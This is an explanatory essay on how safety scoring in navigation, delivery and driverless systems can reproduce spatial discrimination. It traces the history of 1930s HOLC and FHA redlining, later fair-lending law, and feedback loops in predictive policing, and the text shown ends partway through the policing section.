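# How safety judgments in navigation, delivery and driverless systems can reproduce spatial discrimination

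## What does it mean for a machine to judge a place unsafe?

A walking-route planner adds a penalty to every street with many recorded robberies. Most of those streets are in one district, so the best-scoring routes now go around the district, and the planner's users stop walking through it.

That penalty is a safety judgment, meaning a rule, score or learned estimate by which a system treats a place as more or less dangerous. Navigation apps, delivery fleets, driverless cars and chatbots all act on such judgments, often with good reason, since robbers attack pedestrians and couriers, and drivers die on badly built roads. But a judgment about a place also affects the people who live there. Spatial discrimination is worse treatment of people because of where they live or are, when location correlates with race, ethnicity or income. In American cities it does, partly because of redlining, the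 refusal of mortgages and other services to whole areas that lenders rated risky. The planner's detours can therefore follow a racial boundary even if its designers never considered race.

### Four forms of safety judgment

The simplest way for a machine to judge a place unsafe is to follow a rule that a person wrote by hand. In GraphHopper, a routing engine that other companies use to build route planners, an operator can draw a polygon on the map and multiply the priority of every street inside it by 0.7, which makes those streets less likely to appear in a route. Multiplying by 0 blocks the area. *Use preferred routes with avoid options*, from the mapping company HERE, similarly distinguishes "avoid", which the software may override to serve a customer, from "exclude", which it may not. If a van can reach an address only through an excluded area, the software never assigns that job.

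Geofences and lists of ZIP codes are also hard rules. A geofence is a boundary on a map outside which a service or vehicle does not operate. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General, in *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, alleged that in June 2022 Amazon stopped sending its own branded trucks to two Washington ZIP codes, a step the company called an "exclusion". Such a list is a blunt safety judgment if the reason for it is danger to drivers.

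An edge cost is softer. It is the number a route planner assigns to a street segment, and the planner picks the route with the lowest total. *SafeRoute* (2018) describes an earlier planner, SafePath, that smooths San Francisco crime reports into a density map and takes each street's risk from it. Smoothing gives most streets in the same area nearly the same risk, so a penalty that looks specific to streets can end up applying to a whole district.

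Other systems learn a score from examples. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a walking planner built for Manchester and Huddersfield in northern England. One model writes a caption for each street photograph, and a classifier then uses the caption to rate perceived risk as low, neutral or high. The team trained the classifier on 49 images that people had rated, then ran it on 654,115 images.

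Finally, a language model can rate a place's safety when asked. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in a given neighborhood, using a whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). When the question contained only the neighborhood's name, the models had no map or crime table, so the rating depended on what they had learned in training to associate with the name. A traveler may change plans because of that rating, or a developer may feed it into a planner as a risk value.

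In practice the forms overlap. A learned score usually becomes an edge weight, and an operator can draw a geofence around every area that scores badly. Residents can challenge a geofence by pointing to its boundary and asking who drew it, but a score spread over thousands of street segments is much harder to contest, particularly when no person decided that any one of those streets was dangerous.

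### How a weight moves a route

A route planner treats a city as a network in which intersections are points and street segments are the links, or edges, between them. Each edge has a cost. The standard search method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outward from the start and always extends the cheapest unfinished route, until the cheapest way to the destination is certain. Adding safety changes only the cost:

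cost = travel time + weight × risk

A direct route might take 10 minutes and have a risk score of 4, while a detour might take 14 minutes and have a risk score of 1.

- Weight 1: direct 10 + 1 × 4 = 14, detour 14 + 1 × 1 = 15. The planner picks the direct route.
- Weight 4/3: direct 10 + 4/3 × 4 ≈ 15.3, detour 14 + 4/3 × 1 ≈ 15.3. The routes tie.
- Weight 2: direct 10 + 2 × 4 = 18, detour 14 + 2 × 1 = 16. The planner picks the detour.

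The weight sets how many extra minutes a trip may take to avoid one unit of risk. GraphHopper has a comparable setting for time against distance, where a value of 100 means that an extra kilometer must save at least 100 seconds. Somebody has to choose the weight, because crime data cannot determine what it should be.

At a weight of 1.3, every user making this trip walks the direct route, and at 1.4 none of them does. A small change in the weight, or in last year's robbery figures, can therefore move all of these users off a street at once. But a soft penalty mostly affects people passing through. Someone whose destination is inside the district still gets a route there, which they wouldn't under a hard exclusion.

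Many planners multiply by a risk factor instead of adding a risk term, but the resulting formula is similar. Parkinson and colleagues multiply the length of each street by 1 plus its severity, which is 0 for low risk, 1 for neutral and 2 for high, so 100 meters of high-risk street count as 300. This equals length + length × severity, which is the same formula with distance in place of time and with risk that grows with each meter. The calculation works the same way for any kind of danger. *Resilient Routing* (2026) uses it for delivery logistics, with an adjustable weight and with traffic congestion as the "risk."

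A route planner must also assign a value to streets it has no data for. Parkinson and colleagues give streets without photographs a multiplier of 1.5, halfway between the values for low and neutral, to avoid treating them as safe by default. They point out that planners based on recorded crime treat a street with no reported offences as safe, whatever a pedestrian would find there. Police records depend on reporting and patrols as well as on how much crime occurs.

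The risk in the formula should also be a rate. It should be the number of incidents divided by the exposure, which is the number of people or trips at risk. Suppose a busy street has 20 robberies a year and people make 200,000 walks along it, while an underpass has 4 robberies and 10,000 walks. The street's risk is 1 robbery per 10,000 walks and the underpass's is 4 per 10,000, but a planner that only counts robberies will send people into the underpass. Walks are hard to count, so analysts often divide by residents instead, which overstates the risk where many people visit but few live. Nguyen and Lin kept only Los Angeles neighborhoods with at least 500 residents, because crime rates per resident were unstable in parks and other near-empty areas.

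### Why place stands in for race

A proxy is a variable, such as a ZIP code or neighborhood name, that carries information about a protected trait without stating it. How much an American address reveals about race depends on residential segregation, the extent to which groups live in different neighborhoods. Demographers commonly measure it with the index of dissimilarity:

D = 100 × ½ × Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

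Here bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white residents in neighborhood i, and B and W are their totals for the metropolitan area. D is 0 when both groups are spread across neighborhoods in the same proportions and 100 when they share no neighborhood. It is commonly read as the percentage of either group that would have to move for both to be spread in the same proportions.

In *Metropolitan Segregation*, Logan and Stults (2021) use the 2020 census to put the average Black-white segregation index at 55, down from 77 in 1980. Chicago's was 73.8. The typical white resident of a metropolitan area lived in a neighborhood that was 9% Black, and the typical Black resident in one that was 41% Black. Carlson, Logan and Won, in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, find that segregation peaked around 1960 and has now fallen below its 1930 level. But nearly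 half of the remaining segregation is between whole communities, either between cities and their suburbs or between one suburb and another. Replacing an address with its municipality would therefore preserve much of the racial information.

US lenders outside the mortgage business generally may not ask borrowers their race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces fair-lending law, has to estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* describes the CFPB's method. Because 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white, a borrower named Smith starts with a 73% probability of being non-Hispanic white. The CFPB then uses Bayes' theorem to account for the address. For each group, it multiplies the surname probability by the share of that group's US adults who live in the borrower's small census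 area, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

If the agency's six categories are reduced to two, non-Hispanic white and everyone else, and an area holds ten times as large a share of the country's other adults as of its non-Hispanic white adults, the odds that someone there named Smith is non-Hispanic white go from 73:27 to 73:270. The estimate falls from 73% to about 21%. But an address is weaker evidence about one person than about an area's population, and in racially uniform ZIP codes, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), such estimates tend to err by assigning residents to the local majority.

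Deleting race from a dataset does not remove its influence if other data, such as ZIP codes, can stand in for it. Suppose a company trains a model on past delivery incidents, leaving out race but keeping ZIP codes. If the records show more incidents in mostly Black ZIP codes, whether because drivers met more trouble there or because they reported more of it, the model will rate those ZIP codes as riskier, and customers there will get much the same treatment as if race had been included. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and warns that it can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody recognizes it. *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness* (Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi, 2022) describes location as a "stealth" route to bias for the same reason. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) judges fairness through unawareness, the strategy of leaving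 out demographic data, to be generally insufficient.

A lender might be able to delete location as well, but a route planner cannot, because it needs location to compute a route. A company that holds no data on race also has trouble checking whom its rules burden, a problem the CFPB had to work around.

Nguyen and Lin report a correlation of 0.75 between the percentage of Black residents and the rate of recorded violent crime across Chicago's 77 community areas. A planner that used only that crime rate would produce a penalty map much like a map of where Black Chicagoans live. The resemblance would not prove that the planner used race or that the crime data were wrong.

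### Exclusion, impact and averages

Discrimination could mean intentional exclusion, in which an operator avoids an area because of who lives there. Showing this requires evidence of the operator's reasons, such as memos and testimony, and a map alone will rarely be enough.

Disparate impact is a legal term for a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whatever the motive. The group need not be a majority in the affected area, a point *Fairness Through Awareness* makes about cutting off business with any segment in which a protected group is over-represented. For example, if a city of one million people is 30% Black, and a delivery service drops a district of 100,000 people that is 45% Black, the service cuts off 15% of the city's Black residents (45,000 of 300,000) and about 8% of its other residents (55,000 of 700,000). These figures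 establish the unequal burden, but whether it is justified depends on how serious the danger was and whether a milder measure would have dealt with it.

Statistical discrimination means treating individuals by the average of their group. Suppose drivers are assaulted on 2 of every 10,000 trips into one district and on 1 of every 10,000 elsewhere. A dispatcher who refuses trips to the district is responding to a real doubling of risk. But she also turns away 9,998 of every 10,000 trips that would have involved no assault, and a customer there can do nothing to earn different treatment. The unfairness is easiest to see at the district's edge. As Shaham and colleagues observe, a strict line between "high risk" and "low risk" districts means that neighbors on opposite sides can face different policing, insurance costs and decisions on home-improvement loans.

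These categories overlap, and a lawsuit may not depend on any of them. The two ZIP codes in the Amazon case are majority Black and low-income, according to Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024). But the city sued under consumer protection law, where a claim of deception does not require proof of anything about race. It alleged that Amazon kept charging about 48,000 members full price for a service it had withdrawn without telling them. Amazon settled for $8.25 million, according to Rajaee's *Amazon to pay $8.25M to settle DC lawsuit over Prime deliveries* (2026).

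### Safe from what, and for whom?

Whether a justification is good depends on the danger in question, and the word "safe" covers several kinds of danger. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (Xu, Xiong et al., 2020) reports that earlier work used "safe routes" to mean routes that avoid high-crime areas, routes that avoid floods or hurricanes, and routes along well-designed roads.

Avoiding crashes protects the people in the vehicle and those it might hit. Xu and colleagues use a rating of road design from one to five stars, and class roads with one or two stars as high-risk. Few people would object to a planner that steers around a narrow road with a broken surface, but if a city neglects the roads in its poorer districts, the planner will penalize routes through those districts.

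Avoiding crime protects the user, whether a pedestrian, a passenger or a courier. Crime is the danger most entangled with race, but it is still a real risk to users. Parkinson and colleagues stress that fear of violence leads people to change routes or give up journeys, especially where the risk of harassment or violence is highest. Police data under-represent the offences that matter most for the safety of women and girls. A planner built on recorded crime can therefore be unfair to a district and still fail to protect the planner's users. How safe a street feels may also differ from the chance of an attack there.

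Damage to the vehicle is mainly the owner's concern. Xu and colleagues cite a study of 158 catastrophic incidents involving navigation systems, 47 of which came from dangerous routes that left vehicles stranded or sent them into overpasses and roadside objects. People died in the worst of these cases, so damage to property cannot always be separated from danger to life. Vandalism of a parked van, however, harms only property. If a company counts both a broken window and an assault as "incidents", no one can tell from the total whether a district is dangerous for drivers or merely expensive for the company.

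Residents may be hit by a passing car or, if a service withdraws, wait longer for a parcel or find no ride home at night. Route planners usually leave out these harms because they count only the traveler's time and risk. A detour that spares a driver one dangerous junction might send several hundred extra cars a day past a school, and the planner will still rank it as safer unless someone adds the risk to the children.

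## How did redlining turn a judgment of risk into exclusion?

American mortgage lenders in the 1930s also rated places by risk, in their case the risk of losing money. When a borrower stops paying, the lender takes the house and has to sell it, so lenders care what the house will be worth in ten or twenty years, which depends partly on the neighborhood. After house prices fell sharply and foreclosures soared in the Depression, two new federal agencies set out to repair the mortgage market. Staff at both came to rate neighborhoods and to treat Black residents as a threat to property values.

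The practice existed before the word "redlining". Community groups in Chicago's Austin neighborhood coined the term in the late 1960s, after lenders and insurers admitted drawing red lines around areas they would not serve, according to *Redlining and the Homeowners' Loan Corporation* (Hillier, 2003).

### Grading neighborhoods from A to D

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) was a temporary rescue agency. Between 1933 and 1936 it gave new mortgages to about one million homeowners who were in default or had already lost their homes. That left it with a huge portfolio of loans, and in 1935 its parent body, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, began a survey of local housing markets that eventually covered 239 cities. HOLC staff divided each city into areas and gave each area a grade. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, reproduce the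 definitions from the board's 1937 appraisal manual:

- A (green): "homogeneous" areas, in demand in good times and bad.
- B (blue): areas that were still good, like a two-year-old car, but not what people who could afford a new one were buying.
- C (yellow): areas becoming obsolete, with "infiltration of a lower grade population."
- D (red, "Hazardous"): areas where the changes under way in C neighborhoods had already happened.

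Appraisers used the scale to forecast a neighborhood's future as well as to describe its present. They expected neighborhoods to decline in stages from A to D, and they treated the arrival of new kinds of residents as one sign of that decline.

HOLC field agents filled in a form for each area, with help from a dozen or so realtors and lenders in each city. In Cleveland's county, 8 of the map's 14 reviewers came from local lenders or appraisal firms. The grades therefore reflected what the local property trade already believed. Agents noted the age, price and condition of the houses, whether mortgage money was available, and the race and national origin of the residents.

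Many of these forms survive in Mapping Inequality, an online archive that the University of Richmond (2023) describes as the largest collection of HOLC maps. On the form for a D area in Tacoma, Washington, the agent wrote that it might have been a "low yellow" area, a weak C, without "the number of Negroes and low class Foreign families" living there. The agent lowered the grade because of who lived there, and in that sentence gave no missed payments or losses as a reason. According to the bank board's materials, lenders in C areas were already offering smaller loans relative to the price of the house, while in D areas many refused to lend at all.

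Separation from Black neighbors could also protect a good grade. *Inequality map*, from the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, quotes the form for an A area in Merchantville, in Camden, New Jersey, which bordered a Black neighborhood. The agent justified the grade by noting that "high walls separates this section from the colored area to the south." These agents recorded race directly on the form, so they didn't need a proxy for it.

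Almost every Black neighborhood got a D, regardless of its other characteristics, but race was not the only reason for a D. Many D areas had old housing and poor residents, and most people in them were white. In 1930, before the maps were drawn, Black people made up 14.6% of residents in the areas that became D and 1.5% in those that became C.

### The FHA and the price of a mixed neighborhood

HOLC refinanced existing loans. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934, decided which new mortgages from private lenders the government would insure against default. In return, the lender had to offer a lower interest rate, a longer term and a smaller down payment than buyers could usually get. By 1940 the FHA was insuring 13% of outstanding mortgage debt on homes for one to four families, and by 1949 it insured the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

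Congress told the FHA to insure only loans that were "economically sound." FHA officials took this to cover the future of the neighborhood, since a mortgage might run for 20 years or more. Their 1934 underwriting manual, the instructions for deciding which loans to insure, listed "the ingress of undesirable racial or nationality groups" among the more important adverse influences on a neighborhood. A property was to get a lower rating, or none, if such residents might arrive during the life of the mortgage, so the FHA penalized even the prospect of racial mixing. Homer Hoyt, the agency's principal housing economist, wrote in 1939 that a single nonwhite resident on an otherwise white block might begin a "period of transition."

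The belief behind the rule had some basis. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) accepts that racial transition lowered property values at the time, in a market where white owners fought to keep Black neighbors out. It adds that the FHA's own conduct probably made the effect worse.

Skeptics have questioned how strictly the FHA applied the rule, pointing out that race takes up about a page and a quarter of a 1938 manual of more than 500 pages. For a long time nobody could check, because the FHA had destroyed its neighborhood maps and its records of where it insured loans. Fishback and colleagues instead searched county land records in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, where they found more than 16,000 loans. They placed each loan on the later HOLC map and matched borrowers to the census where they could.

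| City | Share of FHA-insured loans in D areas | Share of HOLC loans in D areas | Share of homeowners in D areas (1940) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 1.6% | 23.2% | 23.4% |
| Peoria | 2.2% | 19.4% | 29.8% |
| Greensboro | 1.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% |

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, whose maps became the symbol of redlining, lent freely in the areas it later colored red. In Greensboro, Black people made up 21.5% of its borrowers and 22.9% of homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration insured only one loan to a Black borrower there, although the city had about 1,300 Black homeowners. It insured no loans to Black borrowers in Peoria and 25 in Baltimore.

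Part of this gap arose because Congress wanted the FHA to revive the building industry, and builders put new houses on open land at the edge of town rather than in crowded D areas. The loan counts alone cannot show how much of the gap came from that motive and how much from race. But eleven of the Baltimore loans went to homeowners in Morgan Park, a prosperous, suburban-style neighborhood that a Black college had developed for Black residents. Its deeds barred white occupants, and its streets did not connect with those of the neighborhood next door. The FHA seems to have been willing to insure Black borrowers if they lived in a new and securely segregated suburb, but hardly any such suburbs existed.

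Two Greensboro households show what the agencies' different roles meant in practice. In January 1935, a Black schoolteacher named Hazel got $2,300 from HOLC to refinance her house in an area later graded D. She could not keep up the payments and lost the house in 1940. In 1938, a lawyer named John and his wife Pattie got an FHA-insured loan of $6,000 to build a house in a B area with racially restrictive deeds. They refinanced a year later, after interest rates fell, with a new FHA-insured mortgage. The FHA was a permanent agency, while HOLC stopped making new loans in 1936, except to people buying its foreclosed houses.

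Lenders could respond to the supposed risk with stricter terms instead of exclusion. Savings and loan associations, the main source of long-term home loans before the FHA, had leaders who shared the FHA's prejudices about race and property values. Yet the associations kept lending in areas the FHA would not insure, but asked for a larger down payment or a shorter term to offset the risk.

### Did the maps themselves do the damage?

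The historian Kenneth Jackson brought the HOLC maps to light in 1980 and argued that private lenders and the FHA had used them. Many later writers also blamed the maps for decades of urban decline. Hillier doubts this, mainly because few lenders could have seen them. The bank board made only 50 to 60 copies of each map and gave none to private firms, while several hundred lenders were active in Philadelphia alone. Jackson had relied on interviews in which New Jersey lenders seemed to use HOLC's grades and colors, but HOLC's agents wrote up the answers and may have supplied the terms.

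Redlining also began before the maps. A commission that investigated Chicago's 1919 race riot found that some lenders avoided Black areas altogether, and by 1932 a group of New York lenders was sharing block-level maps of where Black residents lived.

Hillier then tested the maps against Philadelphia mortgages from 1938 to 1950. If lenders had followed the grades, red areas should have had fewer mortgages than otherwise similar areas, but she found no consistent relationship between grade and number of mortgages. Interest rates, however, were higher in areas with worse grades in all five of her samples, and the difference was statistically significant in four. She acknowledges that mortgage counts can't be used to distinguish families that lenders turned away from families that never wanted to move.

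Fishback and colleagues also point out that HOLC had made 90% of its loans before the mapping began, so the maps could not have guided those loans. The FHA was already avoiding the future D areas in 1935 and 1936, before HOLC had mapped any of the three cities, and it kept to much the same pattern afterward. The FHA also had better data. In January 1935 it published a study of Peoria that used figures for each of the city's 1,167 blocks to see whether such data could help rate neighborhoods. Private lenders watched the FHA closely. One in Baltimore wrote in 1937 that an FHA-insured mortgage on a block "gives us a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties." The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) concludes that the FHA's red lines probably mattered far more than HOLC's.

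Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder have the best evidence for the opposing view. They used census data from 1910 to 2010 to compare quarter-mile strips on either side of the borders in HOLC maps of 149 cities. People on both sides had similar access to jobs, shops and transport, but the two sides already differed before the maps existed. Along borders between C and D areas, the Black share of residents was 2.5 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and 6.2 points higher by 1930. Some of the later divergence might therefore have happened without the maps.

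To allow for this, they laid a grid over each city and picked out grid lines where HOLC had drawn no border. They gave most weight to lines whose two sides had differed from 1910 to 1930 in the same way as the two sides of real borders. They used these lines to estimate what would have happened without a map. The racial gap closed to about zero by 1960 along these lines, but grew to 11.3 points by 1970 along the real borders. Relative to 1930, the estimated effect of the border in 1970 is 11.1 points.

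About 6 points of that figure come from the gap narrowing along the comparison lines, and about 5 from the gap widening at real borders. The estimate is therefore right only if the gap at the real borders would also have narrowed without the maps. A second test avoids this assumption by looking only at borders that seem to have been arbitrary, drawn along a convenient street to close off a shape on the map. The two sides of these borders had hardly differed before. The racial gap across them rose from 0.7 points in 1930 to 9.1 in 1970, then fell to 1.6 in 2010.

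Housing showed a similar pattern. Home ownership on the D side stayed 3 to 4 percentage points lower until 1980, while the comparison gap quickly closed. House values on the D side were about 16% lower in 1930 and 27% lower in 1980, but only 2.6% lower by 2010. The ownership result is less certain because it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance once Aaronson and colleagues correct for testing four outcomes.

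Earlier racial differences are less likely to explain later gaps at the borders between B and C areas, because almost no Black people lived on either side in 1930. A racial gap still opened there, passing 8 points by 1970, and home ownership was still 7 points lower on the C side in 2010 (3.5 points at the more arbitrary borders). Aaronson and colleagues attribute less than half of the differences between whole D and C areas to the maps: 15 to 30% for Black population share and home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and 40% for house values.

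Critics object that a border effect does not show who caused it. Fishback and colleagues argue that if hardly any lenders saw the maps, the border studies may be measuring how long the attitudes of the 1930s lasted and how people perceived neighborhood boundaries. NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) summarizes research by Fishback, LaVoice, Shertzer and Walsh, which finds that Black households were concentrated in distressed areas of Northern cities years before the maps were drawn, and that the maps locked in this existing pattern. *HOLC Maps* criticizes studies of the maps' effects for lacking a systematic account of how HOLC had drawn them. The effects of HOLC's maps are also hard to separate from those of the FHA's. Aaronson and colleagues could compare the two agencies' maps only in Chicago, where about 82% of the population lived in areas with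 the same grade on both. They concede that where the lines coincide, their estimates combine the effects of both agencies.

A comparison between cities suggests that HOLC's mapmakers did more than predict the future well. HOLC mapped only cities of 40,000 people or more. In 27 mapped cities just above that size, home ownership rose from 48% in 1930 to 55% in 1980. In 26 unmapped cities just below it, ownership rose from 46% to 58%. The FHA operated nationwide, so it cannot easily account for the difference. But these 53 small cities provide limited evidence about large ones such as Chicago or Philadelphia.

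There is a strong case that federal agencies and lenders harmed neighborhoods by marking them as risky, but only a weak one that HOLC's own maps caused most of the harm. HOLC's mapping method may have spread more widely than its maps. The bank board sent out instructions for making such maps, and its journal reported in 1936 that several hundred lenders had begun drawing their own. Markley's *City Survey Program* treats the HOLC maps more as evidence of how the real estate industry thought about race and space than as tools that lenders used.

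The debate continues. Fishback and colleagues published their loan study in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2024. That year, *Lasting Impact of Historical Residential Security Maps* returned to the border method to examine whether the maps contribute to "experienced segregation," which is segregation in the places people go, not just where they live.

### How a forecast of decline came true

A forecast of decline could cause that decline, regardless of who drew the lines. For example, lenders might expect trouble in a district of sound $5,000 houses and stop making loans there.

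1. Buyers who need a mortgage drop out. With fewer buyers, prices fall by 40%, and a $5,000 house now sells for $3,000.
2. Repairs stop paying for themselves. Before, a house with a bad roof sold for $4,300, so a $500 repair added $700 to its price. Now the same house sells for $2,580 with a bad roof and $3,000 with a good one. The repair adds $420 and still costs $500, so the owner leaves the roof alone.
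3. Landlords buy some of the houses, and rented houses tend to wear out faster. Families who cannot get a mortgage may buy "on contract" instead, paying in installments at a higher effective interest rate. The seller keeps ownership until the last payment, and a buyer who falls behind can lose everything already paid.
4. The next appraiser finds low prices, leaking roofs and few owner-occupiers, and gives the district another D.

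There is evidence for some of these steps. Aaronson and colleagues cite Krimmel's (2017) finding that the number of homes on the D side of HOLC borders fell by 20% relative to the C side between 1940 and 1970. They also estimate that in 1960, after adjusting for residents' income, education and occupation, run-down housing was 6.2 percentage points more common in D areas than in B and C areas, though they have no earlier figure for comparison. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Redlining* describes the same cycle in a ring of neighborhoods around downtown Philadelphia, where banks issued proportionally fewer mortgages. This is compatible with Hillier's results if lenders were already avoiding those neighborhoods before HOLC graded them.

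A lender who thought the forecast was wrong could not safely ignore it. If that lender had to foreclose, the next buyer would also need a mortgage, and no other bank would provide one. Each lender therefore had reason to be cautious because the others were. The FHA's judgment carried such weight partly because every lender in a city could see where it would insure mortgages.

The data also tended to confirm the forecast. The FHA updated its neighborhood research with its experience of the loans it had insured, but a neighborhood where it insured nothing could not build up a record of repaid loans. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Police records can have a similar problem when police use past records to decide where to patrol. So can a delivery company's records once it withdraws from a district, because it then has no data on the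 trips that would have gone well.

A forecast that comes true is poor evidence that acting on it was justified. A banker who checked the old redlining maps in 1960 would have found that areas graded D had done worse, and might have concluded that the appraisers were right. To know whether the appraisers had foreseen the decline or helped to cause it, the banker would have needed to compare those areas with similar ones that had kept their access to credit.

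### The laws against redlining, and their enforcement in 2026

In the 1930s, almost no law stopped a lender from refusing to lend in a whole neighborhood. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned discrimination at every stage of mortgage lending and home insurance. It does not mention redlining, but courts have held that it covers the practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 extended the ban to credit in general. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made lenders report where they made home loans, so that regulators and community groups could see which neighborhoods lenders were leaving out.

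The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 went further than banning discrimination. Krimmel explains that it has federal agencies evaluate whether federally insured banks offer adequate credit to all the neighborhoods in which they are chartered. A bank can obey a ban on discrimination and still do little business in a poor district. By having regulators examine whether banks serve such districts, the act addresses the withdrawal of credit, which is the first step of the cycle.

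Most of the gaps that Aaronson and colleagues measured shrank after the 1970s, and they think the laws may have helped. The gaps shrank more at D–C borders than at C–B borders, which would fit banks responding to the 1977 law, because the people it was meant to help were more likely to live in D areas. But D areas also had older and emptier buildings that were cheaper to redevelop. Since the laws applied to the whole country at once, researchers can't compare these cities with ones the laws didn't cover.

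These laws are still in effect in 2026, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the bans on discrimination in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). California's legislature has passed a bill to let state regulators take over some of that enforcement. The CFPB has eliminated or narrowed long-standing protections in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It then withdrew its 2020 guidance for lenders that wanted to set up special credit programs for underserved communities, calling it "now outdated," according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

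On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the legal groups representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such suit.

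Older settlements can outlast the change in policy. In August the government lost a bid to end a Biden-era redlining agreement with Lakeland Bank, according to *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's Biden-era redlining deal* (Martinez, 2026). Opponents had argued that Provident Bank, which bought Lakeland in 2024, still had millions of dollars to pay out from a mortgage subsidy fund.

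## What did predictive crime mapping learn from police records?

Lenders in the 1930s who expected a neighborhood to decline could help cause the decline, and their records would then seem to prove them right. Police forces took on a similar risk when they began to forecast crime by location. They send officers to streets where they forecast crime, the officers record some of what they see there, and those records go into the next forecast. The amount of harm depends on the type of crime and on who reports it to the police.

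### From past incidents to a patrol list

Crime clusters in a few places. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. To exploit this clustering, place-based prediction software divides a city into small square cells, uses past incidents to estimate each cell's crime rate for the next day, and gives officers a list of the cells with the highest estimates to patrol.

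The best-known product was PredPol, whose maker renamed it Geolitica in 2021. Its method comes from seismology. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary can have a similar effect because burglars often return to the same area. Such a model is called self-exciting, since each event raises the expected rate of further events. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give PredPol's formula for the crime rate λ in a cell at time t:

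λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the cell's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents, at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further incidents that each one sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. A burglary today raises the rate to 0.05. After a week it falls to about 0.035, and after a month it is almost back to 0.02. A cell with a steady rate of 0.04 would rank below this one today and above it next week.

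The formula uses no information about residents, and PredPol's founders called it race-neutral. But police records are its only evidence of where crime happens. The aftershock term also may not add much. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that in a Pittsburgh field experiment, a simple moving average of each cell's past crime counts captured more crime than self-exciting models did.

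Other tools score people instead of places. Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of about 400 people whom they expected to be involved in violent crime. In late 2013, a commander visited a 22-year-old man on the list to warn him not to commit further crimes, although he had no violent record and no recent contact with the police. Place-based software doesn't identify individuals, but people who live in a high-scoring cell may see more of the police because of their address.

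### What the records leave out

An offence becomes recorded crime only if somebody reports it and the police write it down. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses, and about 6% come from police at the scene. Most records therefore don't depend directly on where officers patrol. Drug offences are an exception, because buyers and sellers rarely report each other.

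Many victims do not report crimes to the police. A 2018 federal report cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that Americans reported 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Some police officers have also discouraged victims from filing complaints, to make the figures for serious crime look better.

In one study, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33% for other pairings. The research doesn't support the expectation that reporting is lowest in Black neighborhoods, where many residents distrust the police. The evidence on poverty is mixed. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) describes an early finding that people in poorer neighborhoods were less willing to report crime, and a later one that this holds only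 for men. It also cites evidence that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate. Recorded crime could therefore overstate or understate the danger in a poor or Black district, and nobody can tell which without a local survey of victims.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

To test police records, researchers need a measure of crime that does not come from the police. For drug crime, Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) combined a national health survey, which asks people about their drug use, with a simulated population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California. They used this to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid over the city.

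Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland and mostly followed population density. Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely nonwhite, low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug records and counted how often it flagged each square during 2011. If officers had followed the forecasts, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

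In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. The gap between the forecast crime rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

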